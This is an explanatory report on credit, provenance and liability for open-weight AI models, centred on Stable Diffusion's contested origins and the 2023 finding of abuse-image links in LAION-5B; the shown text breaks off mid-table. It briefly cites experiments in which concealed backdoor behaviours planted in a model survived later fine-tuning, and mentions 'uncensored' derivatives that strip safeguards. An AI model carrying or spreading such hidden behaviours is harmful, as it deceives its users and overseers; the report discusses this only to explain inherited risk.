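# Disputed Credit and Provenance of Open AI Models, and Who Answers for Harm

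## What goes into an open AI model, and what do credit, provenance and liability mean?

An open AI model is a trained artificial intelligence system that anyone can download and run on their own computers. Its core is a file of weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that the model learns in training and that determine what it produces for a given input. Anyone who has the weights can also alter the model. People use open models to write text and code, generate images and control robots, and companies build commercial products on them. Several organisations usually contribute to making a model, and they sometimes dispute who deserves the credit. If someone uses the model to hurt people, the same organisations may dispute who is responsible.

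Most of this sharing happens on one website, Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the primary global platform for open-weight models since 2019. The company's Fall 2026 report, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), counts more than three million public models, according to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). The site's live index, *Models*, listed 3,192,960 in late October.

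That total overstates how many separate systems exist. Each entry is a repository, a folder of files with its own page, and many repositories hold somebody else's model in compressed or converted form. By the end of July 2026, 85.6% of the models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of the repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, according to Hugging Face's summer report, as relayed by 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026).

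### From method to use

An invented model called Heron illustrates the steps. Heron is a speech generator that reads text aloud in a voice copied from a ten-second recording.

Heron begins at a university, where a research group develops a method, meaning a design for the model and a procedure for training it, and publishes both in a paper with code. Nobody can use Heron yet, because its weights are still random numbers and running the code would produce noise.

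Training a model requires examples. To supply them, a group of volunteers gathers links to 100,000 hours of podcasts and audiobooks, transcribes the recordings with a commercial speech-recognition model, and publishes the result as a dataset. The volunteers decide what to include and what to filter out, and most of the speakers never hear about the dataset.

The next step, training, is expensive. A charitable foundation pays for several weeks on a few hundred specialised chips, and a startup's engineers run the training with a doctoral student from the university group. The software generates speech from a transcript, measures how much it differs from the real recording, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After millions of rounds, the errors are small and the weights are useful.

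To release the model, the startup picks a date, writes a licence and a model card (a document that describes a model's makers, training, intended uses and limits), and uploads everything to a host, a site such as Hugging Face that stores the files and lets anyone download them. Some people then modify Heron, some deploy it by building it into an app, and most just use it. The university, the volunteers, the foundation and the startup are upstream because they supplied the method, the data, the computing or the weights. Those who modify, host, deploy or use the model are downstream.

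Organisations often fill several of these roles at once. The chipmaker Nvidia sells the hardware that others use for training, publishes its own models under the name Nemotron, and builds some of those on other companies' weights. It is also buying the main host, Hugging Face, as Deutscher (2026) reported in September in *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face*.

### Base models and derivatives

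Heron's makers started from random numbers, but most people who publish a model start from one that is already trained, called a base model, and alter its weights to make a derivative model. The most common way is fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. For example, a hobbyist might fine-tune Heron on Welsh radio so that it speaks Welsh. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to the base model to change its output. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) uses these four kinds of link to draw family trees from an index of 1.86 million models, and reports that models in the same family resemble one another significantly.

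In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can end up behaving much like the teacher even if it starts from random weights and none of the teacher's weights are copied into it. People disagree about whether this makes the teacher an ancestor, because the answer depends on how "ancestor" is defined.

Some of these families are very large, though their exact size is uncertain. Hugging Face's August 2026 figures, which Constellation Research quotes, show 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, with roughly 180 to 210 more appearing every day. By the Fall report the count had passed 170,000. Alibaba's own figure, which Fortune (2026) reported in August, was more than 300,000, though this may include models on other sites. Researchers still rely on the Hugging Face records, which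 depend heavily on what uploaders choose to declare. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open models, takes its primary data on downloads and derivatives from Hugging Face.

In the August figures, the largest source of derivatives after Alibaba and Google was Unsloth, a community account that republishes other developers' models in compressed or ready-to-fine-tune form. Someone who fine-tunes Unsloth's build of a Qwen model may well name Unsloth as the parent, which puts Alibaba, Qwen's developer, one step further back, where a casual reader will not look. An account name also doesn't always show who did the work. 凤凰网 reports that about one in seven new repositories in September 2026 came from software labelled as an AI agent.

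### Open weights and open source

People call AI models "open" in two senses. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whatever the licence allows and however little the publisher reveals about the training data. "Open-source AI" is a stricter, disputed label. It also requires that anyone may use the system freely, and that the publisher supply enough information or code for others to study and modify it.

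Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examines includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks for. The Initiative's article on the year's surge of open releases, *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, cautions that public availability does not necessarily mean openness. Licences can also fall short of the Initiative's ten-point definition, which rules out discrimination against fields of endeavour. A licence that lets anyone download a model but forbids its use in surveillance therefore fails, even if the ban is sensible.

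For questions of origin, the missing training data matters more than the licence, because weights do not come with a list of the recordings or pictures used to train them. An outsider could run Heron for years without learning whose voices it was trained on. Developers can disclose more. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code together.

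### Why a publisher cannot recall weights

A company that runs its model on its own servers can read users' requests, refuse them, change the model or close an account. It gives up that control when it releases the weights, because they are ordinary files and a downloaded copy works without any connection to the publisher. The publisher can delete the original page, and the host can remove every copy on its site, but neither can delete copies that people have already downloaded. A corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. The publisher may still have legal rights under the licence, but these don't enable it to switch the model off.

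When an organisation runs a foreign open-weight model on its own machines, the publisher may have no way to see the running copy, update it or collect data from its users, according to *Models don’t have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study from the technology company Cisco and the model-testing firm VAIL.

A publisher also cannot count on its safeguards surviving. In late October 2026, Hugging Face's index of popular models listed a new release by the Chinese company DeepSeek and an "uncensored" version from an account named dealignai, last updated a day after DeepSeek's own. A compressed version from another account had 1.38 million downloads, compared with 117,000 for DeepSeek's original. Many people who run a well-known model therefore got it from someone other than its maker.

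### Six kinds of information about origin

Model provenance is the factual history of how a model's makers derived its weights. Chang and colleagues use the term narrowly, so that two models share provenance only if a chain of derivation connects their weights. Each step in the chain is direct descent, formal distillation or a mechanical change such as compression. A common design, common training data, a similar name or similar behaviour is not enough.

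They then separate provenance from five other kinds of information people have in mind when they ask where a model comes from. For Heron, the answer is different for nearly every one.

| Kind of information | What it covers | Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational attribution | Who developed, released, licensed or distributed the model | The university group, the startup and the host |
| Model-weight provenance | The chain of base models and alterations behind the weights | The startup's training run, with no earlier model behind it |
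| Data provenance | Where the training and test data came from, and what people did to it | Podcasts and audiobooks, through the volunteers' dataset |
| Model-mediated training influence | Other models that wrote, labelled or graded training material | The commercial speech recogniser that produced the transcripts |
| Operational control | Who hosts, updates or has technical authority over a running copy | Whoever runs that copy |
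| Behavioural characteristics | Measurable likeness to other models | Odd pauses that also occur in a rival model trained on the same audiobooks |

The odd pauses show why likeness is weak evidence when it stands alone. Neither model descends from the other. They have audiobooks in common.

The most debatable part of the scheme is its treatment of distillation. Chang and colleagues count formal distillation as a provenance link, but not training on synthetic data, which is material generated by another model. In both cases one model's outputs shape another's weights, and a company that suspects a rival of copying its model is unlikely to be satisfied by the distinction. Some limit is understandable, though, because so much text on the internet now comes from AI models that a looser rule would link almost every new model to every other.

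Real models can have more complicated origins than Heron. Nvidia's AceReason-Nemotron-7B, according to its documentation, was further trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek had built on Alibaba's Qwen weights. The model's publisher is American, but its weights derive from the work of two Chinese companies. 华尔街见闻 reports that most of the American open models above 100 billion weights that appeared in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed, converted or hardware-adapted versions of Chinese ones.

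Which origin matters depends on the concern. Someone afraid that a foreign company could read users' messages or cut off the service should ask who hosts and updates the running copy. A sanctions lawyer needs to know where the publisher is legally based. Someone worried about hidden flaws should look at the weights and the data, because later versions of a model can inherit flaws. Chang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers planted concealed behaviours in a model and found that the behaviours survived later fine-tuning. Those experiments used deliberate sabotage, so they do not show that every upstream fault persists, but they do show that renaming a model and training it further does not guarantee that inherited flaws are gone.

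### Whose model is it?

Suppose the startup had trained Heron to add a faint watermark to its audio, so that software could recognise the speech as artificial. Two years after release, a stranger fine-tunes Heron to stop adding the watermark and posts the altered version. A fraudster downloads it, copies a young woman's voice from a video, and uses it to phone her father and ask for money, which he sends. A reporter then asks everyone involved whose model it is.

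The university group says that it invented Heron and that the startup only ran published code. The foundation put Heron on the cover of its annual report but now says it only paid a computing bill. The volunteers say they supplied the voices but did not train the model. The startup says that Heron is its product but this version is not, and that the licence forbids impersonation. The host says the model belongs to whichever account uploaded it. Something similar happened with a real model, the image generator Stable Diffusion, which a university group and two companies each had some claim to have made.

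Everyone in the Heron story may be answering honestly, because the reporter's question combines at least four questions and each party has picked the one that suits them.

Credit is public recognition as a maker of the model, and deciding who deserves it is a judgement about contribution. Several parties can deserve credit at once, so crediting the volunteers doesn't diminish the university's work. The evidence is in papers, author lists and code histories. The doctoral student who helped run the training has a strong claim to credit, but may have had no say in whether the model was made public.

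Where the weights and the data came from is a matter of fact that doesn't depend on who deserves credit. The fraudster's version descends from Heron even if the stranger deleted every mention of the name. Publishing the method does not make the university a source of the weights.

A party controlled the release if it could have stopped it. The startup held the files and chose the release date. The foundation had a veto only if its grant agreement gave it one, so that agreement is better evidence of its control than the annual report. The stranger alone decided to post the altered version, and the host could have taken it down once someone complained.

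Liability is legal responsibility for harm, usually a duty to pay compensation. A court would ask what each party did, what duty it owed to people like the father, and whether its conduct caused his loss. It might hold a party liable for its own act, or hold several parties jointly liable for a wrong they committed together. Statutes add categories such as "provider" and "manufacturer", which may not match the everyday idea of who made the model. Accountability is broader than liability. It means having to explain one's conduct and face consequences for it, and a university or a foundation can impose that on its own staff without a court. The fraudster is the obvious person to sue, but the father will probably never find him. The father can easily find the startup, the foundation and the university, because they all put their names on Heron when it came out.

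## Who made Stable Diffusion?

Stable Diffusion is a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. It came out in August 2022 as a file of about two gigabytes, small enough to run on a home computer with a good graphics card. Like the imaginary Heron, it came from several organisations: a university laboratory in Munich, two startups and a group of data volunteers. Two months after the release, one of the startups asked Hugging Face to take down a new version that the other had published.

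The fullest record of the model's origins is the High Court of Justice's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). Getty, a photo agency, sued Stability AI, the British startup that paid for the computing. The judge, Joanna Smith, quotes chats and emails from the summer of 2022, before the parties began to dispute credit, but she had almost no testimony on who released the first versions. Emad Mostaque, who founded Stability and ran it at the time, did not appear as a witness.

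### The method

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, guided by text. Doing this to every pixel takes a lot of computing. CompVis, a computer vision group led by Professor Björn Ommer at LMU Munich and earlier at Heidelberg, worked out a method that needs less. A separate network compresses each training picture into a much smaller "latent" representation, the diffusion model works on that, and the network expands the result into a full-size image.

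The group published this method, latent diffusion, on 20 December 2021. The hosting company DeepInfra reproduces the paper's citation, which lists Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann, Dominik Lorenz, Patrick Esser and Ommer, in that order. Esser worked at Runway, a startup that sells AI tools for creative work.

A day later CompVis put its code and a set of trained weights online, and it added an updated model in April 2022. In their court case, Getty and Stability agreed that Stability had no responsibility for that model. Stability's own technical expert testified that the paper and the published code supplied the underlying architecture of the first Stable Diffusion. So CompVis had an invention and a working model before Stability contributed anything, but it lacked the data and computing power to train a much better one.

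### The data and the computing

The data came from LAION, a German non-profit that Christoph Schuhmann, a high-school teacher, started with two people he had met on a chat server. The newsletter article *LAION Roars* describes how a script searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for pictures with captions. CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a caption fits a picture, scored each pair, and the volunteers kept those with high scores. Their first dataset, in August 2021, had about 400 million pairs, and CompVis used it for its own latent diffusion model. The second, LAION-5B, came out in March 2022 with 5.85 billion pairs. Both datasets contain captions and links to the pictures, so anyone who trains on them has to download the pictures.

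*LAION Roars* puts the cost of the larger dataset at roughly $10,000. Mostaque donated between $9,000 and $10,000 to LAION, and Stability admitted in court that it had also let LAION use its computers for free around the time LAION-5B appeared. Stability therefore supported the data work as well as the training.

Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager, agreed with Rombach to give him and another CompVis researcher remote access to a cluster of chips that Amazon made available to Stability. In October 2022 Mostaque said the training took 150,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips, or 24 days on 256 of them, according to imaginAIry's *Q&A with Emad Mostaque*. At the $4 an hour he quoted, that comes to $600,000, about sixty times what the dataset cost. LMU's website reported in September 2022 that the scientists had trained the model on Stability's servers, and Ommer credited the extra computing and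 training examples with making it one of the most powerful image generators.

It is harder to establish whether Stability did much more than pay. Stability wrote in its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* that its generative AI team had supported the work, and that the model drew on ideas from Katherine Crowson, its lead generative AI developer. The chats show that by June 2022 Stability was discussing the training with Rombach, Esser and CompVis. A later exchange between Stability employees suggests that the company had done more than fund the cluster, but the judge found it inconclusive about how much more.

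Early testers and OpenAI also contributed to Stable Diffusion, though they get little attention. The testers rated pictures that a first version produced, and LAION used the ratings to build a filter that picked out the more attractive images for further training. OpenAI did not join the project, but its CLIP model helped to select the data, and CLIP's text encoder is a fixed component of Stable Diffusion 1.x, where it processes the user's description. OpenAI had published CLIP openly, so nobody needed its permission. By the weight-based definition of provenance in the previous section, OpenAI has a better claim to be a source of the model than some organisations named in the launch announcement.

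### The launch

During the training, Mostaque wrote to possible backers. On 21 June 2022 he asked an investment firm to support "our cutting edge open image model". A week later he told Amazon that the CompVis team was "part of team stability now", although Rombach did not become a Stability employee until the autumn. The judge read this as the way collaborators normally talk, which is plausible. But an investor who knew nothing else about the project would probably have concluded that the model was Stability's.

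Two days before the announcement, Schuhmann checked with the group that they would present Stable Diffusion as a "cooperative Stability-EAI-LAION-Compvis effort". EAI is EleutherAI, a research community known for open language models. Schuhmann's description left out Runway, but nobody in the quoted exchange objected.

In the same chat, Apolinário Passos, an engineer at Hugging Face, suggested releasing the academic model under another name. Stability was about to run a commercial image service on the model, and people already saw "Stable Diffusion" as a Stability brand. If someone made horrible pictures with the unfiltered download, he wrote, it would be hard to explain that the academic model and the company's service were separate. The group kept the name. Mostaque said in Weights & Biases' *Emad Mostaque*, a podcast interview from November 2022, that Rombach and Esser had chosen it by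 themselves.

Stability announced the model on 10 August, saying that Esser "from Runway" and Rombach of LMU had led the work, with support from EleutherAI, LAION and Stability's own team. On 22 August, versions 1.1 to 1.4 became publicly available on CompVis's pages on Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. The High Court later held that Stability had not published them there. CompVis thanked Stability on its page for "a generous compute donation". The licence named "Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser and contributors" as the copyright owners.

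Anyone who followed the links could therefore see who had done what, but many people read only the headlines. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) appeared four days before CompVis released Stable Diffusion to the general public. Stability also had a website, DreamStudio, where people could use the model without installing it. By mid-October, Mostaque was claiming that DreamStudio had more than 1.5 million users, while Stability reported more than 200,000 downloads of the open version in a press release. If those figures are right, far more people had used the model on Stability's site than had downloaded it.

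### The dispute over version 1.5

Mostaque said that version 1.5 was not a big improvement on 1.4. In the October question-and-answer session, he said its release was delayed because the developers wanted more time to deal with dangerous uses and because Stability was taking over the model's repository from CompVis, which until then had made its own decisions. He said that lawyers were working on the transfer and that it was nearly complete.

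*The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2022) reports that there was also political pressure: on 22 September Anna Eshoo, a member of Congress from California, had asked two White House offices to restrict access to open image generators, in a letter that focused on Stability. Mostaque told his audience he was working hard to avoid a ban.

Runway published version 1.5 on its own Hugging Face page without waiting. The page's edit history, Hugging Face's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* (2022), begins on 20 October, when a Hugging Face employee created the model card.

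Stability's complaint is known only from Hugging Face's description. In *Legal issue(s)*, a public thread on the model's page, Hugging Face staff member julien-c wrote that Stability had requested a takedown and had called the model "a leak of their IP" (intellectual property). Hugging Face was still waiting for a formal legal request and did not know what agreements, if any, the two companies had. It left the model up, flagged the rights as disputed, and asked both companies to explain themselves, in public if possible.

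Runway's chief executive, who signed as Cris, replied in the thread that Esser and Rombach had developed Stable Diffusion, that version 1.5 continued the latent diffusion research, and that there had been no breach of intellectual property. He then thanked Stability for its "compute donation to retrain the original model". CompVis had used a similar phrase in August, but Cris used it to present Stability as a donor rather than the owner it claimed to be.

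Stability's lawyers then withdrew the request, and Hugging Face closed the thread. Neither Hugging Face nor Runway explained the withdrawal in the thread. Commenters suggested various reasons, including a misunderstanding of the licence and fear of bad publicity, but none offered evidence.

Runway had the stronger case about who led the work, since Stability had said the same thing in its own announcement. But Runway's chief executive claimed too much credit for the latent diffusion research when he described it as work "that we created and published". Esser was the fourth of five authors, and the project belonged at least as much to a university group. The chief executive also treated the 2021 method and the 2022 model as one thing, which makes the computing and the data look like minor additions, and he did not mention LAION.

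Stability's claim to own the model looks weak. Paying for training does not by itself make a company the owner of the weights, and the licence on the earlier versions named two researchers, neither of whom worked for Stability at the time. The company may have had a fairer complaint about timing, if Runway knew that the others wanted to wait. But Mostaque had said the developers wanted the delay, and Runway, which employed one of the two lead developers, released the model anyway. It remains unclear whether the two companies had ever agreed on who could release what.

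### Version 2.0

Five weeks later, on 24 November 2022, Stability released version 2.0, which was much more clearly its own model. It published the model on its own GitHub and Hugging Face pages, with its own name on the licence. Rombach was by then Stability's head of research, and his team trained the model from scratch on a new selection of LAION's data. They also replaced OpenAI's text encoder with OpenCLIP, an open equivalent.

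Mostaque explained the replacement in TWIML AI Podcast's *emad* (2022). OpenAI had never disclosed CLIP's training data, so Stability could not tell where the model had learned some of its concepts, or control them. Fortune (2022) reported that the new version also made it harder to generate nudity, images of celebrities and imitations of named artists.

Who made Stable Diffusion depends on the version. Despite the name, version 2.0 is not a derivative of version 1, because it uses none of version 1's trained weights. The two versions do share a general design, a data supplier and a lead researcher.

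In the November announcement, Stability again credited Rombach and Esser with leading the first release, and named Ommer as head of their group. But it now listed Rombach as "Robin Rombach (Stability AI)". In August it had described him as a researcher at LMU, where he was when he did the work. A reader new to the story could easily have thought he was a Stability employee when he led the first release.

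| Party | What it contributed to version 1.x | Evidence | What it claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompVis at LMU Munich | The method, code and earlier models; published versions 1.1 to 1.4 | Code pages and licence quoted by the High Court of Justice | The model "builds upon our previous work", with thanks to Stability, Runway and LAION |
| Robin Rombach | First author of the paper; joint leader of the model's development | Stability AI's announcement; the licence | With Esser, praised "open, collaborative research efforts" |
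| Patrick Esser and Runway | Esser co-wrote the paper and jointly led development; Runway published version 1.5 | Stability's announcement; the thread that julien-c opened | Esser and Rombach developed it; Stability donated computing |
| Stability AI and Mostaque | Computing, publicity and an uncertain amount of technical help | CompVis's thanks; internal chats | "Our" model in emails to backers; later, "a collaborator" |
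| LAION | The training data | Both sides in the Getty case agreed on it | Schuhmann expected billing as a partner |
| EleutherAI | Support of an unspecified kind | Stability's announcement | Its lead researcher said it was "working with and supporting" the others |
| OpenAI | CLIP, for selecting data and reading the user's text | Model cards; *LAION Roars* | Made no claim in the dispute |

### The accusation against Mostaque

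Over the next year each organisation simplified the story in its own favour. In written evidence to Congress in May 2023, Stability AI (2023) said it had collaborated with "research partners" to release the model, but did not name them in that sentence. The university's magazine portrait of Ommer, LMU's *Structures in the fog* (2023), introduces Stable Diffusion as a model that he developed and does not mention Rombach, Runway or Stability in that line.

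In June 2023, after interviewing more than 30 people, Forbes accused Mostaque of a series of exaggerations. PetaPixel's *'So Many Things Don't Add Up'* (2023) summarises the article and his reply. Forbes alleged that he had promoted Stable Diffusion through press releases that did not mention its origins. Ommer told Forbes that Stability "did not even know about this thing when we created it" and had "jumped on this wagon only later on". He added that with a big enough press department, you "can rebrand history in your interest".

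Mostaque answered that Stability had repeatedly and publicly described itself as a collaborator on the first release, alongside the LMU group and Runway. The August 2022 announcement supports his account, as does the November podcast, where he called Stability a "catalyst", named Esser and Rombach as the lead authors, and said that "attribution should be given". Forbes was wrong if it meant that all of Stability's publicity hid the model's origins, though some of the company's other press releases may well have left them out.

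Ommer and Mostaque were partly talking about different things. Ommer is right if "this thing" means latent diffusion, and Stability conceded this in court. But he can't be right if it means the model that the public downloaded in August 2022, because his own researchers trained it on Stability's machines. Mostaque's defence is accurate about his public statements, but it doesn't cover what he told potential backers in private.

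A similar dispute over credit involved Midjourney, a rival image generator. Forbes also reported that Mostaque's pitch documents had claimed that Stability "co-created" it. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, said that Mostaque had contributed nothing beyond a very small donation. Mostaque replied that he and Holz had discussed creating it together before Stability chose to work separately, and that the documents had always listed Midjourney as independent.

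### What the credit was worth

Stability had the most to gain from being credited with Stable Diffusion. It gave the model away, so it had to make money elsewhere, and Mostaque told Weights & Biases that the value could not lie in the models themselves. He expected to earn money from DreamStudio, from selling access through Stability's servers, and from building custom versions for companies with large film, music or image archives. Such customers are likely to go first to the firm they believe made the original. Investors may have reasoned the same way. The venture firms Coatue and Lightspeed backed the company, and Mathews and Garfinkle (2024), in *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI's 'complicated' founder*, describe how that relationship soured within months. In court, Stability described its support for CompVis as purely speculative and said there was no sign that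 it had received anything in return except goodwill, though goodwill was very valuable to a company that needed to attract customers and investors.

Runway sold creative tools, and its reputation for original research set it apart from companies that only built on someone else's model. Turing Post's *Runway Chronicles* notes that Runway and Stability both became unicorns, private companies worth more than a billion dollars, thanks to the same model.

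Credit builds an academic's reputation, which helps attract students, grants and job offers. Rombach's credit led to a senior post at Stability. Mostaque also promised that 10% of Stability's revenue from running any open model would go to developers, with half of that going to the people who had made the model, even if they worked elsewhere. Under that scheme, being listed as an author would have been worth money. Schuhmann gained the least financially. He turned down several job offers from technology companies and kept working for LAION without pay.

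Stability lost senior staff despite being known as the maker of Stable Diffusion. PetaPixel's *Stability AI, Makers of Stable Diffusion, Could Be in Huge Trouble* reported that Rombach, Blattmann and Lorenz left the company in March 2024. Despite its title, the article says the three "essentially created" the model at a German university. They had written the 2021 paper with two other researchers. SiliconANGLE (2024) noted that the chief technology officer and several vice presidents had reportedly left before them, and that the company was spending about $8 million a month. Fortune (2024) reported that Mostaque resigned within days of the researchers' departure, after quarrels with investors.

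That same month Stability sent the US government a submission on open models, *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). In the main text, Stability said that its Stable Diffusion family underpinned up to 80% of all AI-generated images. The figure dates from August 2023, only weeks after Stability released its first major successor to version 2 for download, so it presumably includes many images from the 1.x versions. In a footnote, Stability said that CompVis had released version 1.0 and Runway version 1.5, and that the two organisations maintained the repositories.

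## Who answered for the abuse images linked to Stable Diffusion 1.5?

Stability had good reason to be exact when it told the US government in March 2024 that Runway had released version 1.5. Three months earlier, a Stanford researcher had reported that the dataset behind Stable Diffusion contained links to images of child sexual abuse. The child-safety non-profit Thorn and the Stanford group had also found, in June 2023, that offenders were using version 1.5 to make such images. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* calls version 1.5 the most popular base model among these offenders.

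Continued use of the pictures in the dataset harms the children shown in them, whatever the model produces. A separate harm occurs when someone uses the model to make abusive images of other children. Several of the parties answered for one harm but did not address the other.

### The audit

The Stanford report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), appeared on 20 December 2023 and examined that dataset, LAION-5B. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.) David Thiel was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studies online harms. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that he began the work in September, after an outsider spotted a suspicious entry and couldn't get anyone to act on it.

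American law doesn't let most researchers look at such images, even to check what they are, so Thiel's team relied on hashes. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Child-protection bodies keep lists of hashes of known abuse images, so a computer can recognise one of these images without anyone seeing it. A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies, while a perceptual hash also matches resized or compressed ones.

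The team started with links that LAION's own software had rated as probably unsafe. It submitted them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches each picture and compares its perceptual hash with those of known abuse images. Matches went to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may lawfully view the images and could discard false matches. The team then used the confirmed matches to widen the search, ran a Thorn program that looks for images not yet on any list, and compared the dataset's exact hashes with an American list. The researchers viewed no abuse images themselves, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, and they reported the addresses to child-protection bodies so that the images could be removed.

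They found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse Material*. The suspected instances made up fewer than one in a million entries, but the report called the count a significant undercount. The hash lists are incomplete, and about 30% of the links the team checked no longer worked, although they may have worked when developers downloaded the pictures for training. Thiel told Hendrix that the true number was probably 30 to 50% higher, and that his gut feeling was two to five times what he had found.

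### What the audit could not show

Thiel audited a dataset and did not measure its effect on any model. He writes in his report that the images do not necessarily influence a model's output "drastically", because a model may be able to produce abusive pictures by combining other things it has learned. He thinks they probably have some influence, and he is particularly concerned about repeated copies of one picture, because they reinforce the likeness of a specific victim. Measuring the effect would require training the same model again without those images and comparing the two. The retraining would cost about $600,000 at the price Mostaque quoted, and the comparison would involve producing illegal images.

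The audit also doesn't establish which of the pictures Stable Diffusion's developers used. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, on a copy of the model, version 1.5 descends from version 1.1, whose training began with 237,000 steps on the English-language part of LAION-5B. If each step used 2,048 pictures, the batch size on the card, that stage covered about 485 million of the subset's roughly two billion pictures. So the developers probably didn't train the model on most of the subset. But LAION later matched 788 entries there to hashes from Thiel, and a random quarter of the subset would include nearly 200 of them. The developers therefore very likely trained the model on some of the suspected images, though nobody can say which.

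Thorn argues that the size of the effect doesn't matter, because removing the images would have produced different weights, and so everything the model generates, including innocent pictures, derives partly from them. This is a moral objection to any use of the model, and it would hold even if the images had made no measurable difference to what the model can do.

### LAION withdraws and cleans the dataset

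LAION took its datasets down on 19 December 2023, the day before the report came out. LAION (2023) said that it had filtered the data before release, had zero tolerance for illegal content, and offered "only links to content on the public web, with no images". *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes an earlier, similar defence. When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B and wanted them removed, one of the dataset's authors replied that the website hosting them was responsible.

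The defence is accurate about what LAION distributed, but LAION built the dataset so that people could download the pictures and train models on them. It also knew of the risk. 404 Media found a 2021 chat in which LAION's lead engineer wrote that the team had tried to eliminate illegal links but "there's no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022 a user reported a suspicious entry on Hugging Face, and a LAION-5B engineer answered seven months later. Thiel mainly criticised LAION for writing its own filters without consulting a child-safety organisation. He told Hendrix that with such an organisation's help, LAION could have removed every known abuse image while assembling the dataset.

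LAION did roughly that in 2024. On 30 August, it announced a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. LAION (2024) said it had obtained more than 16 million hashes from British and Canadian child-protection groups, plus Thiel's list, and removed 2,236 matching links. Thiel had worried that publishing a corrected dataset would give offenders a list of what was missing. LAION therefore also deleted some 65 million other entries, so that comparing the old and new versions doesn't reveal the illegal ones.

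LAION called 2,236 a strict upper bound on the links its partners knew about, since many were probably dead, and said it refuted claims of "many thousands". The second claim goes too far because LAION compared exact hashes, which miss altered copies, and could find only images already on a list. Stanford had initially suspected more than 2,236.

LAION had a fairer complaint about notice. It said it learned of the report from the press one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months, and that researchers who find a security flaw normally first tell the people who can fix it. In its announcement, LAION accepted "full accountability for the accuracy of our publications", but in a disclaimer at the bottom it denied responsibility for what the links lead to. Still, of all the parties, LAION explained its error most fully and did the most to correct it.

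The correction has left a misleading record. In June 2026, the Hugging Face page for part of the cleaned dataset listed models as trained on it that were last updated in October 2023, ten months before the cleaned dataset came out. The old address now leads to the new page, so the models' links presumably moved with it. A reader checking what those models were trained on could wrongly conclude that their developers used the cleaned data.

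### What the companies said

Soon after the report appeared, a Stability spokesperson told 404 Media that Runway had released version 1.5, that Stability's own models used a filtered subset of LAION-5B, and that Stability hosted only versions with filters against unsafe requests and outputs. In August 2024, Stability again said that it had not released or maintained version 1.5, in a comment to IEEE Spectrum for *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), an essay by two AI safety experts.

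Stability was right that Runway had published version 1.5. But Stability had paid for the training and supported the dataset, and julien-c reported that in October 2022 it had asked for the model's removal as a leak of its own property. If the remark about a filtered subset extends to version 1, it is less reassuring than it sounds, because the filters on the model card for the 1.x versions select pictures for size, attractiveness and the absence of watermarks, none of which is a safety check.

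Runway did not reply to the IEEE Spectrum authors. It removed the model from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, days after one of them, David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, asked why it was still available. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained". That may be true, but it doesn't explain the timing, and the quoted sentence doesn't mention the abuse images.

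Hugging Face's spokesperson, Brigitte Tousignant, did not directly answer when the IEEE Spectrum authors asked why the company still hosted the model. She said Hugging Face did not tolerate abuse material, used various safety tools and encouraged people to use a safer variant. After the model disappeared from the site, she said Hugging Face had not removed it and suggested the authors contact Runway.

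Civitai, an image-model sharing site popular for pornography, kept version 1.5 and hundreds of derivatives online. It told the authors that it had no knowledge of the training data and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. Both parts of this answer are hard to believe. The model card names the dataset, LAION-5B, and describes it as "not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms and considerations". Evidence of misuse had been public for over a year. Civitai had also signed a set of child-safety principles that Thorn helped to write, and had co-written the accompanying paper with Hugging Face, Stability and others. Thorn cites that paper as evidence of a consensus that hosts should withdraw any model that can produce abuse images, at least until it is fixed.

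Stable Diffusion 1.5 was the most popular image generator on Hugging Face. Jeff Allen, a data scientist at the Integrity Institute, found that it had over six million downloads in a month. One automated system can download the same file repeatedly, so this doesn't mean six million people used it, but it was plainly in heavy use. The company that had paid for its training and the company that published it both said they were not maintaining it.

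### Who could have acted, and who did

| Party | What it could have done | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| LAION | Check links against lists of known images before publishing | Withdrew the dataset in 2023 and cleaned it in 2024 |
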